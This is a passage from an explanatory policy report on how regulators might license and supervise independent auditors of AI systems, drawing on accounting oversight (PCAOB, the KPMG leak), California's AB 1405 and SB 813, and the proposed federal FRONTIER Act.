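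Agencies may also fail to use what they collect. Illinois exempts reports on companies' internal models from freedom-of-information requests and must limit access to staff who need to know. Some secrecy is sensible, since the reports may describe security weaknesses. But Arnold and Llerena worry that information relevant to national security could go unused in a state agency that lacks the expertise or authority to act on it. They want states to share such information with governors, legislators and the federal government.

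The public can judge a regulator only if someone outside it repeats part of its work. In New York, the comptroller did this by re-examining the 32 audits the regulator had reviewed and calling the helpline, which required no access to any company's software. Other governments could give a public auditor the same task and have it publish how many faults the regulator missed.

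## Licensing and supervising the assessors

Customers and regulators who cannot check an AI system themselves usually cannot tell a careful assessor from a careless one either. In the earlier example, outsiders passed 95 of the 100 good sepsis systems and only 10 of the 100 bad ones, so a hospital could be about 90% confident in a system that had passed. Now suppose one assessor passes every system, and the developers of all the bad systems hire it. All 100 bad systems then pass, and the hospital's confidence drops to 95/195, or about 49%. The hospital learns almost nothing from a pass, even though every other assessor is as strict as before.

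A supervisor can try to keep such an assessor out of the market. Registration gives the public a list of who does the work. Accreditation and licensing add a judgement that the assessor is competent, which the supervisor can later withdraw. Independence rules forbid conflicts of interest, such as owning shares in a client, and a cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it audits. But an assessor can satisfy all these rules and still do a poor audit. To detect that, someone has to review the audit or repeat part of it, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

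### The board that inspects company auditors

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely policed one another through peer review, which gave firms that reviewed each other a reason to be lenient. Weeks after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte, another large firm.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. A firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can fine firms or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a levy, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding a fee.

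The board's results suggest that inspectors find many problems and that auditors have been slow to improve. In 2023, inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% at the four largest firms. Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. An auditor with too little evidence may also still have reached the right conclusion.

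Better evidence comes from countries that refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more willing to report bad news.

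The board's worst failure involved its own staff. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then went back and altered their work on some of those audits. In 2019 the firm admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty. An AI supervisor would be especially exposed to such leaks, because it would hire from the same few hundred specialists as the assessors. A long cooling-off period for its staff would help protect its inspection plans but would make recruiting harder.

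Inspectors of company accounts can also compare an audit with detailed standards that took decades to write, but nobody has agreed on how many times an assessor should try to break a model's safeguards before reporting that they held. A board for AI assessors could begin by checking simpler things, such as whether the assessor ran the tests it reported, kept the logs and disclosed what the developer had refused to show.

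### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI assessors. AB 1405 requires certain auditors to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Virginia's governor had approved a bill on verification organisations in April (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026), although the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls that law the first of its kind in the nation.

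Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| | AB 1405: registered auditors | SB 813: designated verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Anyone who audits a company's controls for compliance with state law | Nobody |
| Check on competence | None before registration | The state reviews expertise, methods and independence |
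| Payment by the audited company | Allowed, if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, but not tied to the result |
| Sanction | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of designation |
| Deadline in the statute | Register open by 1 January 2029 | Criteria published by 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline in the order | 1 December 2027 | 1 May 2027 |

The order does not change the date on which registration becomes compulsory, 1 January 2029, so auditors will be able to register for about 13 months before they have to.

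AB 1405 covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a frontier developer follows its published safety framework, as SB 53 requires, would probably count. An assessor that tests the 90% sepsis claim for a hospital probably would not need to register, because the hospital is asking about accuracy rather than legal compliance.

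To register, an auditor gives its contact details, its certifications, the laws it audits against and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits its standard procedure, including the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor must print its registration number on its advertisements, and customers can use the number to look up who the auditor is. But the state does not test the auditor's ability, so customers cannot tell from its registration whether its audits are any good.

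The rules on reports are more useful. The auditor must set out the scope and results, suggest remedies for faults where appropriate, and say whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe anything within the scope that it did not assess and any important gaps in its access. If the sepsis developer were subject to such an audit and refused to show nine of its ten test runs, and those runs mattered to the audit, the report would have to disclose the refusal. But the law entitles only the audited company to the report and does not require the company to publish it.

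Auditors may not check their own work, and they may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company until their part is finished. An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. The final law leaves this out, so auditors can seek a job with the company as soon as their part is finished. Federal law bars a firm from auditing a company's accounts if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit within the past year. AI specialists are scarce, and a similar rule might discourage some people from becoming auditors, but it would remove an obvious temptation to write a favourable report in the hope of a job.

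The agency in charge may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but the law does not provide for routine inspections or repeat tests. California therefore supervises its auditors much as New York City supervised hiring software, where the regulator waited for complaints and the approach worked badly. A company that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and its customers may never see the report. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to know about bad work, so it matters that the law forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who report it.

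Supervision can also be expensive for small assessors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford it, but a university research group probably could not. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could pay the rest.

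The law also treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as meeting its independence rules, and their existing regulator, the California Board of Accountancy, handles violations. The board knows auditing well, but it will need AI expertise to judge whether an accountant tested a model properly.

### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, but it gives them a modest reason to pay for one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq takes this to mean that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

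Suppose the sepsis system fails to flag a patient, the patient dies, and the family sues. The developer could show the court that a designated verifier had examined the system, but the family could reply that the verifier had tested an older version. The audit could also hurt the developer if the report identified the fault and the developer never fixed it. This gives developers a good reason to act on an audit's findings, but also a reason not to commission an audit if they expect bad news.

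Stronger legal protection would persuade more developers to take part. It would also make a lenient certificate more valuable, because a developer could use it to avoid compensating people harmed by its product.

### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on strengthening the state's AI safety laws. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the Government Operations Agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on that date. Under the report's proposals, large developers would have to meet state safety standards, and licensed verifiers would turn those standards into tests. Verifiers would assess the companies continuously and give regulators unredacted findings. Illinois, by contrast, will receive only a redacted copy of each developer's annual audit.

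The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

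The report leaves the legislature to decide who would choose and pay the verifiers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, notes this while praising the report in *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supporters' reactions. Licensing alone would not remove the pressure that Saurous described if developers could still replace their verifiers.

Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would make audits more expensive, but assessors could benefit if they were allowed to use CalCompute. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. CalCompute could replace such gifts when assessors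 use models that anyone can download, but they would still need OpenAI's help to run its private models.

California may soon have stricter audit rules for data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Opens Public Comment Period on Proposed Data Broker Updates* describes regulations that would stop auditors from relying mainly on managers' assurances. Under penalty of perjury, executives would have to certify facts about the auditor's access and state that nobody had tried to influence the audit. Such a rule would suit AI audits too, because an assessor often cannot tell what a company has held back.

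None of the November recommendations is law. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with the legislature on independent verification.

### Competing verifiers

The idea of licensing private verifiers owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2023 they proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. The regulators would compete for AI companies' business by finding better or cheaper methods, and a regulator that let its clients fall short of those outcomes could lose its licence.

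The nonprofit Fathom campaigns for a similar model. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed tests into law. The law would specify only the required result, and competing verifiers could improve their methods every few months.

The federal FRONTIER Act would put the idea into practice. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. According to Fathom (2026), which welcomed the bill, it would hold both AI companies and their verifiers to a single standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". The government would license several verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. In September Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. The bill was still before Congress in early October and will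 lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

Competition could also make checks less thorough. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and cost. He compares them with the credit rating agencies, which also had government approval. He also thinks many customers would not push for stricter checks, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

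Fathom answers that verifiers are accountable for what happens afterwards. How well this works depends partly on how many clients a verifier has. Suppose all its clients are equally valuable. If it fails one client's system, it loses that client, but if it wrongly passes the system and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all its clients. A verifier with 20 clients will do better by being honest if the chance of losing its licence exceeds 1 in 20. With four clients, the chance must exceed 1 in 4, and a verifier with only one client has nothing extra to lose. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the threat of losing a licence is weakest for the assessors of the most dangerous systems.

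The government must also be willing to carry out its threat to ban a verifier. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because too few would remain, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. If only three verifiers could assess frontier models and the government banned one, the other two might not be able to take on its clients. Fines and temporary limits on new work would be easier to impose.

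Because disasters are rare, regulators also learn little about a verifier's quality from whether its clients have caused one. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 98% for the careful verifier's clients and 90% for the careless one's. If a regulator thought a verifier equally likely to be careful or careless, five years without a catastrophe should lower the estimated chance that it is careless only from 50% to 48%.

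Judging verifiers by outcomes would work much better for the sepsis system, because a few hospitals could collect hundreds of cases in a year. But the FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophic risk, where the method is weakest. Regulators could look at lesser failures instead, such as a break-in by a company's agents after its verifier had said the company's controls would prevent one. They could also repeat some of each verifier's tests and plant known faults to see which verifiers find them. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a disaster is imminent.

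Scholl considers random assignment as a remedy but thinks it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve. It would end competition for clients, but a supervisor could assign verifiers at random and still pay them for accuracy, as in Gujarat. Verifiers would then have a reason to develop better methods without having to please the companies they examine.

Scholl also criticises Fathom's version for leaving out the meaningful penalties that private regulators can impose on developers in Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Under Fathom's version, a verifier that finds a serious fault can punish the developer only by giving up its fees. A verifier is more likely to act on moderate faults if it can impose a moderate penalty and keep the client.

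### Standards that assessors write themselves

Assessors can set their own standards before legislators act. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has written AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. The more than 200 researchers and evaluators who signed the September 2026 letter also want common standards. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they urge companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest.

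A shared standard can strengthen assessors' position in negotiations. If a developer demands a veto over publication, an assessor that refuses alone may lose the work to another. If all the well-known assessors have promised to refuse, the developer must drop the demand, hire someone less respected or go without an outside assessment. This works only while the assessors keep their promise, and each would gain by breaking it quietly. Publishing the terms of every assessment would make a breach harder to hide.

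But assessors have interests of their own. If they write the standards, they could require a large permanent staff, which would keep out small competitors, or frequent, lengthy audits, which would bring them more work. Customers, regulators and people whom AI systems might harm should also have a say in the rules. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the state must report the groups' findings to the legislature. The companies will probably press for cheaper audits, which is a useful check on assessors but also a reason not to let the companies dominate the groups.

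### When the law requires an audit

A legal duty can make audits more common but less thorough. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assessors may then find it harder to win support within the company for deeper changes. Engineers are likely to tell an assessor more when they have asked for help with a problem than when their managers just want a certificate.

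Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, also worries about empty exercises, but she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. She and O'Shaughnessy could both be right, because they are concerned with different companies. A mandate may make developers that already invite thorough assessments more guarded, but it will also force companies that would never have invited an assessor to admit one. Companies that avoid voluntary audits are likely to include some of those that most need them.

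The minimum standard may be low when a company is audited against its own plan, as Illinois requires. Complying with little effort is harder if the assessor chooses some of the tests after the company has submitted its system, and if a supervisor repeats a few of them. Siegel-Singh, who favours paying assessors from a pooled fund, also wants them to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Competitors could then see if an assessor did only the minimum.
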